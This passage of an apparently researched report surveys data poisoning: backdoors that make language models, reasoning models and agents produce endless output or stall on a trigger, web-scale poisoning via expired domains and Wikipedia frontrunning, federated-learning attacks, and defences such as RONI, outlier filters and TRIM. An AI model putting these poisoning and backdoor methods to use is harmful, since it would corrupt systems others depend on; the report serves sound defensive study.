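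The poisoned models ignored the number of repetitions requested and always kept writing until they reached the limit, but requests for long articles or program code were unaffected. Ordinary customers seldom ask a chatbot to repeat a word thousands of times, so an attacker would have to keep sending such requests to disrupt the service.

The poisoning rate was also high, since the one poisoned example was 10% of the training set. If the nine clean answers averaged 400 tokens, the poisoned answer made up about 82% of the answer tokens. The experiment doesn't show that one such example would work among 10,000, or that a current fine-tuning service would accept it.

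Gao and colleagues also built denial-of-service backdoors, using an ordinary-looking phrase as the trigger. They poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning examples for four open models and removed the end marker from the poisoned answers. Removing the marker alone had little effect on three of the models. When the poisoned answers also followed a simple pattern that could continue indefinitely, the models responded to the trigger with 3,000 to 9,700 tokens on average, compared with about 90 to 150 for unpoisoned models. In the strongest version, the researchers changed the training objective to discourage the end marker, and the models averaged 13,700 to 16,384 tokens.

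These backdoors are designed for an attacker who controls the fine-tuning and then publishes the model for others to download. Someone who only contributes examples to another developer's dataset usually can't remove the end marker, because the training software normally adds it.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users may see only the answer. An attacker can therefore lengthen these steps without making the answer look strange.

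In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained five reasoning models to add one or two redundant checks, depending on how many times a trigger word appeared. They fine-tuned each model on 100 clean and 200 poisoned examples. With the trigger repeated twice, outputs were roughly three to six times as long as those of models fine-tuned on clean data. In a smaller test, 20 poisoned examples for each trigger strength were enough to implant the backdoor. The backdoor still worked when the models were told to be concise, and after further fine-tuning on 100 clean examples.

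The extra output was small in absolute terms, because even the longest average was under 900 tokens. The extra steps also often helped. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 64% of triggered questions correctly, compared with 28% for the comparison model. The comparison model had learned from short worked solutions, so some of the reasoning the researchers count as wasted may have restored useful steps.

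In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) caused much greater delays. They put passages of plausible but empty deliberation, with a minimum length of 20,000 or 40,000 words, before the reasoning in their poisoned examples. Across six models, the trigger made reasoning 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

Liu and colleagues' results show that the final answers were unaffected for only some models, although they describe the answers as unaffected. With the longer passages, the two largest models lost no accuracy on triggered GSM8K questions, while two smaller ones lost more than 80%. An operator might well notice such a drop, although it would appear only on questions containing the trigger.

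The lowest poisoning rate tested was 10% of examples, which lengthened the reasoning about as much as 40% did. The poisoned examples made up a much larger share of the text than of the examples, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. If the clean reasoning averaged 2,000 words, poisoned examples of 40,000 words each would make up about 69% of all the words at the 10% rate. A developer who sorted the training examples by length would find them immediately. The same check would probably miss the examples in *BadReasoner*, which contain only a few extra steps.

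An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can get stuck without writing much text. Gao and colleagues trained agents to run a program that never ends, issue a command that waits for more than a day, or keep trying to buy a product whose purchase button doesn't work. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and they lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most 2.3 percentage points. Poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data for the programming agents and 20% for the others. The shopping attack also required the attacker to place the faulty product on the website.

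Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the agents' fine-tuning. But these attacks used the ordinary training objective, so poisoned data alone might be enough if a developer trained on it without checking it.

### What poisoning adds

Attackers can also waste computation with prompts alone. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reports a prompt of meaningless words that raised the average reply length of Meta's LLaMA-2 chat model from 128 to 6,019 tokens. *ThinkTrap* searches for 20-token prompts that produce long answers, guided only by the length of each reply. It worked on all eight models tested, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. The search usually cost less than a dollar per prompt.

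Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NaturalSloth* that ordinary-looking requests for impractical, pointless tasks caused excessive output in a wide range of models, so attackers may not even need strange wording. Gao and colleagues turned to poisoning because plainly worded requests didn't produce enough text in 2024, so the newer finding weakens the original case for it.

An attacker who controls an agent's tools can also slow the agent down without poisoning its training data. The attacks in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) fill the agent's context with extra messages, return oversized results, or report false timeouts so that the agent tries again.

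Researchers disagree about how much long answers harm other customers. Li and colleagues sent 5 to 10 hostile prompts a minute to their own server, which had 16 processors. Its throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal, and some processes crashed. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that attacks based on long answers are largely ineffective against modern serving systems, because of optimisations in the software that schedules requests.

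A collapse like the one on the test server seems unlikely for a large provider. Ten 4,096-token answers a minute come to about 680 tokens a second. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 was handling 63.2 billion tokens a week in June 2025, or about 104,000 a second, so those ten requests would have added less than 1% to its load.

Poisoning mainly makes an attack more reliable for an attacker who is willing to keep sending requests. Liu and colleagues compared their backdoor with OverThink, an attack that inserts decoy puzzles into material the model reads. The backdoor more than doubled the usual length of reasoning in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for OverThink, though they tested only one model. A backdoor can also stay in the model after the operator has blocked a known set of hostile prompts.

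Poisoning has a clearer advantage if the trigger is something customers already type, such as a company's name, because they then set off the fault themselves. An attacker might also drop the trigger and train the model to give slightly longer answers to every request. The short outputs of the clean comparison models in *BadReasoner* suggest that models readily copy the length of their fine-tuning examples, but none of these experiments tested poisoning without a trigger.

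Poisoned data could make a service expensive to run. A service that writes a million answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each, would spend $5,000 a day at $10 per million tokens, the price Li and colleagues list for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025. Poisoning that made every answer 30% longer would add $1,500 a day. An attacker would have to send about 9,200 requests a day to add as much through answers of 16,384 tokens each.

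### Caps, time limits and quotas

A cap on output length limits the cost of any one answer. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the poisoned GPT-4o would have written about 4 times its usual amount on repetition requests, instead of 34 times. But the same cap would also cut off legitimate long reports and programs, and if the cap stops a reasoning model before it reaches an answer, the customer gets nothing.

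Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported tests of two other defences in a conference presentation of *ThinkTrap*. One interrupted each request after about 1,024 tokens to let others run. This stopped a single prompt from monopolising the processors but slowed genuine long answers. The other stopped answers that became repetitive, but it had limited benefit because the hostile prompts often produced varied text. It should work better against the repetitive output in Gao and colleagues' main experiment.

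Quotas work better if they count tokens instead of requests. Under a limit of ten requests a minute, a user could receive ten answers of 500 tokens or ten of 16,384, which use about 33 times as many tokens. A quota of 20,000 output tokens a minute would allow 40 of the shorter answers but only one of the longer. An attacker could get around a token quota with many accounts, and ordinary customers who set off the fault by accident would use up their own quotas.

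Agents need limits on tool use as well as on text output. A time limit on programs would end both the endless loop and the day-long wait, and a limit on repeated actions would stop the futile purchases. The task would still fail, but it would no longer keep the system busy.

None of these limits helps against sponge poisoning, because the network still produces a single label. Cinà and colleagues call for checks on energy use as well as accuracy. A fixed energy threshold would be hard to choose because their clean networks ranged from 62.7% to 76.7% of full energy. An attacker who knew the threshold could also tune $\lambda$ to stay below it.

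## How does bad data reach a deployed model, and has it disrupted real services?

Poisoned data can reach a model through anything its developer collects from outsiders, such as spam reports, malware samples or web pages. Operators have described attempts to use some of these routes, but confirmed disruptions are rare. In the clearest case, from 2013, altered files led Microsoft's antivirus program to quarantine harmless printer software. Nobody has publicly established who altered the files.

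### Reports and feedback from users

Anyone with an account can send feedback, and a large free service can't vet every account holder. An attacker's influence depends mostly on their share of the reports about one sender or one kind of message. Suppose a mail service receives a million spam reports a day, and a small shop's newsletter normally attracts 20 of them. Someone who reports the newsletter from 200 accounts would supply only 0.02% of all reports that day, but 91% of the reports about the newsletter.

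The main obstacle for an attacker is the cost of running convincing accounts, because an operator can ignore reports from new accounts, limit how many reports each account makes, or give more weight to users whose earlier reports proved accurate.

In a 2018 blog post on attacks against machine learning, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence of the attempts, because it comes from the company that received the reports, but there is no comparable evidence that they disrupted the service. Bursztein gave no figures for their effect on the filter's accuracy, and the spammers wanted to get their own mail delivered, not to block other people's.

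Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the best-known supposed case of poisoning through conversation. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Two days later Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

Many of the worst posts came from a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay echo whatever a user typed without necessarily learning from it. Other offensive posts were replies to ordinary questions. Tay may have picked these up from earlier conversations or from the public data Microsoft used to build it, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a technical account that would settle which. MITRE lists Tay as a case of data poisoning, but the evidence that poisoned training data led Microsoft to switch the chatbot off is only moderate.

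### Shared threat databases

VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, lets anyone upload a file and see whether dozens of antivirus programs flag it. Security companies download the files and the verdicts, and some use them to train detectors. An anonymous uploader would struggle to supply a noticeable share of all the files, but could easily supply most of those that resemble a particular program. The defamation experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that 0.06% of the training examples can be enough to get a chosen program blocked. A company can reduce the risk by removing near-duplicates, keeping a list of files it knows to be safe, and analysing samples itself before accepting another company's verdict.

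MITRE's catalogue also includes a suspected poisoning of VirusTotal, which researchers at the security company McAfee reported in 2020. They noticed an unusual number of samples from one family of ransomware, uploaded within a short time. The samples had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% alike. Someone had used an automatic rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants didn't run, but antivirus programs assigned them to the ransomware family anyway.

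This is strong evidence that someone flooded the database with altered samples. The motive is less certain, because someone testing whether variants could escape detection would also upload many of them. McAfee's account doesn't show that any detector became worse.

The most serious allegation concerns Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In August 2015 Reuters reported that, according to two unnamed former employees, the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files. They said staff would insert malicious-looking code into an important, harmless file and submit the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals that flagged the altered file might then flag the original too. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. Kaspersky denied running any such campaign and said it had been a victim of similar attacks.

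Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that many customers called in March 2013 because Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. His team took about six hours to find the cause. The printer file closely resembled one that Microsoft had already classified as malicious, and that file was a legitimate one with bad code added. Over the following months, the team found hundreds and then thousands of legitimate files that someone had altered in this way.

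The disruption is therefore well supported, but Kaspersky's responsibility for it remains unproven. It is also unclear how much the error involved a trained model rather than simpler rules for matching similar files. The weakness is the same in both cases, because the system's definition of malware depends on files that strangers submit.

Kaspersky had openly demonstrated a related weakness a few years earlier. It created ten harmless files and reported them to VirusTotal as malicious. Kaspersky told journalists in January 2010 that up to 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous within a week and a half. When companies copy one another's verdicts, 14 of them may agree because of a single wrong label.

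### Web pages that change after someone has chosen them

A developer who trains on web pages relies on millions of site owners, and an attacker can become one of them cheaply. Many datasets of captioned pictures contain only web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million pictures. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes using a list that is years old.

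Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how to exploit the delay between compiling a list of picture addresses and downloading the pictures. A web domain lapses if its owner stops paying for it, and whoever buys it next can put a different picture at every old address. They call this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the pictures see different things. The attacker can't change the captions but can buy domains whose pictures have suitable ones.

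At 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or in COYO-700M, a similar collection (about 75,000). With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older collections were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on cheap expired domains the day it was released, because its compilers had taken nearly a year to assemble it.

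Buying expired domains on an old list of image addresses lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download from that list. To test whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests for the images without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test the effect of poisoning, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image classifier on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a similar test, it made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as sexually explicit more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted specific pictures. Poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of a dataset is probably not enough to reduce a model's accuracy broadly, so an attacker limited to that share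 would do better to target one narrow subject, as Nightshade does.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had done this. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed owners and started serving different pictures. They still had the original images for one collection, and found one such domain there. Its new owner was just showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, though they couldn't inspect every altered picture there. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack of this kind on either collection by August 2022.

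### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on downloaded snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Anyone can edit an article, and other editors usually undo vandalism quickly, about half of it within five minutes. But any vandalism present when the snapshot program reaches an article stays in that copy permanently.

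The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes the time at which it starts. If it reached article $i$ at time $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ in the previous snapshot, which started at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$, and the current snapshot starts at $t_0$, then it should reach the article at about

$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before its snapshot, a tactic they call frontrunning. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early may be removed before it. Allowing for both, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller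 editions have more predictable snapshots.

The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on hostile accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. The estimate also assumes one attempt per article, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often on a few chosen pages.

The effect on a model would depend on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia, which makes up 1.5% of The Pile, the collection used in the vaccine experiment. If an attacker completely rewrote 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, and those articles were of average length, about 0.1% of The Pile's text would be poisoned. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an older language model, so the same attack would have poisoned about 5% of BERT's training data.

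### What has changed since

To prevent split-view poisoning, the compiler of a list can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Anyone who downloads the picture can recompute the hash and discard the file if it doesn't match. Six of the collections now publish hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. Three collections released after the first version of the paper still came without hashes.

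A hash check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a site compresses its pictures. One collection from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals, so a developer who required an exact match would lose 62% of the surviving images. Looser hashes that allow small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a looser hash.

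For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended taking the articles in random order over a longer period, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted moderators could apply corrections. Editors undo about 90% of vandalism within a day, so the delay would keep most of it out of the snapshot. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem. An attacker could still target articles that get little attention or languages with few moderators.

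Neither remedy works for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with and no editors to undo changes. An attacker may not even need to own a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines public comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. A poisoned comment reaches the training set only if the crawler collects it and the developer's filters don't remove it. The paper's method, HALFLIFE, estimates how much poison survives both steps. This estimate is useful because most experiments start with the poison already in the training set.

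### Contributed datasets and insiders

Public repositories let almost anyone publish a dataset for others to download. If a developer fine-tunes a model on one dataset alone, that dataset's author controls all of the fine-tuning data. If the developer mixes ten datasets of equal size, each author controls 10% of the examples. A single web page could rarely supply so large a share of a model's training data. However, an attacker must persuade people to use the dataset, which is difficult without a useful collection or a trusted name.

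A hash proves that a file is the one its author published, so it can't detect data that the author poisoned before publishing. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that maintainers are trustworthy. To check for this kind of poisoning, a developer has to read samples, test a model trained on the data, and find out who made the data and how.

An insider can reach the same data without persuading anybody. Employees, contractors who label examples and administrators of the training computers may be able to change part of a dataset or, in some cases, all of it. Access limits, records of every change and review by a second person make this harder, but an insider may know how those checks work.

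ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said its commercial models were unaffected, and it later accused the intern of tampering with code. This is a confirmed case of insider sabotage, but not of data poisoning or of a disrupted public service.

### Devices that train a shared model

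In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to some of the participating devices, such as users' phones, and combines the updates they return. The training data never leaves the devices, so the company running the server cannot inspect it.

If the server averages the updates, one false update can ruin a training round. Suppose 100 phones each report how much to change one parameter. Ninety-nine send +0.1, and the attacker's phone sends −20. The average is about −0.1 when it should be +0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

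Researchers have proposed several more robust ways to combine updates. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, while the median takes the middle value. Krum uses the single update closest to its neighbours. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) found attacks that succeed against all three.

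Their attack estimates which way each parameter would move in an honest round, then pushes it the other way. Suppose 80 honest phones propose changes to a parameter that average +0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker's 20 phones send values just below the lowest honest one. The trimmed mean discards the 20 lowest values, which are all the attacker's, and the 20 highest, which are all honest. The remaining 60 values average about −0.03, so the parameter moves the wrong way even though the server discarded every false value. Against Krum, the attacker's phones send nearly identical false updates, which look trustworthy because they are so close to one another.

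In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices. These are the error rates of a neural network on MNIST when the attacker knew only the data and models on those 20. In the label-flipping attack, the same devices followed the normal training procedure but used wrongly labelled data.

| Method of combining updates | No attack | Label flipping | False updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
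| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |

False updates, which are model poisoning in the narrow sense, did far more damage than false data because an attacker who writes the update directly isn't limited to what training on a dataset would produce. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published a stronger attack of this kind in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, which searches for the most harmful update that the server's method will still accept. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by about 45%, compared with 11.8% for Fang and colleagues' attack and 30.0% for another earlier one.

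### How many devices could an attacker control?

The same two researchers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, then questioned the assumptions behind such results with colleagues in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). They point out that earlier studies let the attacker control 20% to 50% of the devices, usually out of 50 to 100. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

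The researchers think an attacker who sends false updates could realistically control at most 0.01% of phones, since the attacker would have to break into each phone and keep access to it. For the keyboard, that is still 100,000 phones. Buying that many at $25 each would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app. People with that access could earn more by stealing passwords. The researchers put the limit at 0.1% for an attacker who only feeds bad data to an unmodified app.

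The server also selects only a few devices in each round. If it picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all devices are compromised, a compromised one takes part in about one round in 200. In Fang and colleagues' main experiments, all 20 compromised devices took part in every round.

At these lower rates, attacks did much less damage. With plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under false updates. On a dataset of shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% under data poisoning and to 76.4% under false updates. The figures for a third dataset, of handwritten characters, are inconsistent. In the introduction, the losses are 2 percentage points from data poisoning and 10 from false updates, but in the results section they are about 5 and 2.

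Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which seems too strong given that accuracy on one dataset fell nine points. Their case is stronger for servers with a simple safeguard such as norm-bounding, which shrinks any update above a set size. The −20 in the earlier example might become −0.2, which would make the average +0.097, almost exactly right. With this or another robust method, the attacks lower accuracy by at most about one point at realistic rates.

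The low figures depend on some choices that favour the defender. The researchers recorded the model's best accuracy in any round, which assumes the operator can recognise and keep the best version. In a longer test, with 0.1% of devices sending false updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by somewhat less than 5% under norm-bounding and not at all under two more resource-intensive methods. Attacks have also developed since then. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that earlier attacks were weak because their false updates reinforced one another within a round but not across rounds.

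The largest disagreement is about whether an attacker can register many fake devices. Fang and colleagues say that an attacker can, and so can control a high share of the devices. Their attacks became effective once 10% to 15% of devices were compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks mass fake registration. Their conclusion is therefore more relevant to a large company that checks each device, and Fang and colleagues' results are more relevant to an open project that accepts anyone.

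Banks and hospitals also use federated learning, typically in groups of no more than 100 organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning by these organisations' customers had no effect, even with plain averaging. They consider false updates unlikely, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and remain there, or a member would have to break its contract. But a group can be small, and an attacker who compromised two out of ten hospitals would have the same 20% share as in the laboratory.

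### Poisoning as protest

Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public around the start of 2026, asks website owners to help corrupt the data that AI companies collect. Participants add links to their sites that lead the companies' crawlers to poisoned material, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism reports that the material is computer code with logical errors. It also repeats a source's claim to The Register, which first reported the story, that the organisers work for major US AI companies. The organisers are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check this.

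The project's website says that its organisers agree with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that they want to damage AI systems in response. Some supporters in the Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain* had more modest hopes. One argued that even a temporary decline in AI would give people time for other action. Another saw poisoning as a way to enforce payment, by giving clean data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that scrape.

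Critics say the plan probably won't work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies filter and clean their data before training. A commenter on Hacker News objected that recent progress comes largely from reinforcement learning, which bad web pages wouldn't affect. TechRadar also warns that poisoning could harm the wrong people, because specialised models in hospitals and banks often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. That danger exists only if the developers of those models scrape the same material from the web.

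The campaign takes encouragement from research showing that a small amount of poison can be enough. But the 250-document result depended on a made-up trigger, and faulty code without one has to compete with all the correct code in the training set. Poisoning even 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token training set would take 11 billion tokens, or 11 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. Poison Fountain might work better against a rarely used programming library, because the training set would contain little correct code for it.

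Some code models would also be hard to poison through websites. StarCoder2, for example, learned its code from files in public repositories, so poisoned code on a web page wouldn't enter that kind of dataset unless somebody also uploaded it to a repository.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests whether crawlers collect the output of Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in generated pages, and whether data filters remove it. According to the study, nobody had previously measured the output of text and code tools in actual use. Commenters in 11 online forum threads claimed that Poison Fountain's output would pass the filters, while those in 16 threads expected the filters to catch it. Even if some of the output reaches a training set, that wouldn't show that a model trained on it got worse. There seems to be no published measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a deployed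 model.

### False answers from live search

Other campaigns have produced visible errors, but probably without changing any model. In June 2026, users of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary then repeated the claim to people who asked whether he was dead. The group had 46,000 followers by August. Reddit said it used AI to detect coordinated fake posts but had taken no action against the group because it considered the content obvious satire.

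A search summary draws on pages the system retrieves when someone asks a question. A false page can therefore affect the answer without entering the training data, and the operator can correct the answer without retraining the model. Some of these errors also appear so quickly that they probably come from search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up article ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours, far too soon for a developer to have collected the page, trained a new model on it and released that model.

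The same distinction applies to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov reports that researchers accused the network of trying to make AI models reproduce propaganda, and that popular chatbots were later found to cite its sites. A citation usually means the chatbot found the page through search. The network may also have influenced what models learned in training, but citations alone can't prove it.

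These incidents misled users, and an operator might well switch off a search feature that kept doing so, but they are weak evidence for data poisoning. No publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show poisoned training data disrupting a deployed service. The public record may be incomplete, because companies have little reason to announce such a case.

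## Can training be made to resist poisoned data?

Developers can make training resist a small amount of poison, but the methods with the strongest guarantees greatly reduce accuracy and tolerate at most a few dozen poisoned samples on tasks harder than recognizing handwritten digits. Methods that reduce accuracy less discard suspicious examples. They stop crude attacks well, but an attacker who knows about them can often design poison that gets through. The limit that Kearns and Li proved for every learner applies to all these methods.

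### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues built a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) for SpamBayes. To check a message, RONI draws 20 messages from the training mail and trains a filter on them. It then trains a second filter on the same 20 plus the message being checked, runs both filters on 50 other messages, and counts how many more mistakes the second one makes. It does this five times with fresh draws and averages the results. If the message adds too many mistakes, the operator leaves it out of training.

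About 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate. Each dictionary-attack message caused the filter to misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more of them, compared with at most 4.4 for any ordinary spam message. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues call these results preliminary. The gap is also fairly narrow, so an attacker could probably stay under the threshold by sending more messages with fewer words in each.

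RONI works because its training sets are tiny. One message among 21 is nearly 5% of the data, so its effect is easy to see. The effect of adding one message to 10,000 would usually be too small to measure.

The focused attack gets past RONI because the message it is meant to block isn't among the 50 test messages. An operator could catch the attack only by testing on messages similar to its target.

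RONI also scales badly. Checking 10,000 messages means training about 50,000 small filters. SpamBayes can do this because it trains by counting words. A neural network trained from scratch on 20 examples would learn almost nothing. With a larger sample, each check would need more computation and the effect of one example would be harder to see. RONI may also miss examples that do harm only in combination, since it checks them one at a time. Jagielski and colleagues found that RONI did poorly against their attacks on regression.

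Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusting the filter's score cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so spam may still score higher. They trained a filter on half of the mail, scored the other half, and chose new cut-offs from those scores. The new cut-offs kept all legitimate mail out of the spam folder. But with only 1% of messages poisoned, the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have to do much of the sorting themselves.

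### Removing outliers

An outlier filter discards training examples that lie too far from the rest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated how much harm the worst possible attack could do to a classifier protected by such a filter. Their filter has two rules. The "sphere" rule removes an example if it is too far from the average of its class. The "slab" rule measures the distance only along the line that joins the two class averages. Together, the rules define a permitted region $F$, and the attacker can put poison anywhere inside it.

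With $\rho$ poisoned examples per clean one, the loss on clean data after the attack is at most about

$$\min_\theta\Big[L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\rho\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big].$$

The reasoning is the same as for the bound by Suya and colleagues described earlier, except that this bound is computed by searching for the model that gives the lowest ceiling instead of using only the clean model.

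To compute the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the permitted example that the current model gets most wrong, then adjust the model to reduce the combined loss. The examples they find also form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is close to the most damage an attacker could do.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that the model performs about as well on new data as on the clean training data, and that discarding clean outliers hardly changes the model. It also requires a convex loss, meaning one where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, which rules out deep networks. Because the calculation needs the clean data, it can help assess a filter during design but can't certify a model already trained on suspect data.

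Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class averages. Even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% when the task was to tell the digit 1 from 7 or photographs of dogs from those of fish. The calculated ceilings were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, many irrelevant to the verdict, which leaves a lot of room for poison inside $F$.

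A real developer has to calculate the class averages from data that may already be poisoned. When the filter used averages calculated this way, 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The poison moved the class averages, which turned the slab and let in examples that the original filter would have rejected. With five or fewer poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the digits were still safe. A developer with even a small set of trusted examples could avoid much of this problem by calculating the averages from those.

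The later attacks by Koh and colleagues, discussed earlier in this report, passed five kinds of filter. One of these removes any example too far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. If the attacker puts six poisoned examples in the same place, each has five close neighbours and passes, however far the group is from the real data. The researchers proved that, against a two-class support vector machine, poisoned examples concentrated at two distinct points can do as much harm as a more scattered attack.

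Another filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that fit it badly. Koh and colleagues get past it by first choosing harmful parameters and then looking for poison that fits them well. Once training has moved the model towards those parameters, the poisoned examples fit well and some of the clean ones fit badly. A developer might also try regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so limits the influence of any one example. This can backfire, because a more constrained model is less able to fit the poison as a few exceptions.

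Removing duplicates would catch exact copies, but an attacker could vary them slightly.

### Trimming during training

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed for regression, fits the model and identifies the poison at the same time. It looks for both the parameters $\theta$ and the set of examples $I$ that give the smallest total error:

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \sum_{i\in I}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad |I|=\frac{n}{1+\hat\rho}.$$

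Here $n$ is the number of training examples, poison included, and $\hat\rho$ is the developer's guess at the number of poisoned examples per clean one. TRIM starts with a random set of the right size and fits a model to it. It then keeps the examples closest to that model's predictions, fits again, and repeats until the error stops falling.

The threshold classifier from earlier shows why this can work. Class A had 100 clean examples around 0 and five poisoned ones at 200. A random set of 100 of these examples averages at most about 10, even if it includes all five poisoned ones. The poisoned examples are then about 190 away from the average and the clean ones less than 20, so the next step drops the poisoned ones and the average returns to about 0.

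In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, models trained with TRIM had mean squared errors within 1% of those of unpoisoned models for every attack and dataset. Standard robust methods such as Huber regression, which gives distant points less weight, did much worse.

But TRIM needs a good guess at the amount of poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested guesses from 0% to 10% and found that the results depended heavily on the guess. Suppose there are 1,000 clean examples and 80 poisoned ones, and the developer guesses 4%. TRIM keeps about 1,038 examples, so at least 38 of them are poisoned. If there are only 40 poisoned examples and the developer guesses 10%, TRIM discards about 95 examples, at least 55 of them clean. The discarded clean examples may include rare but important cases, because a model fits unusual examples worst.

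Sever, a method that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, applies to a wider range of models. It trains a model, calculates the gradient of the loss on each example (the direction in which that example pulls the parameters), and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes the examples that pull hardest along that direction, then repeats the process on the remaining data.

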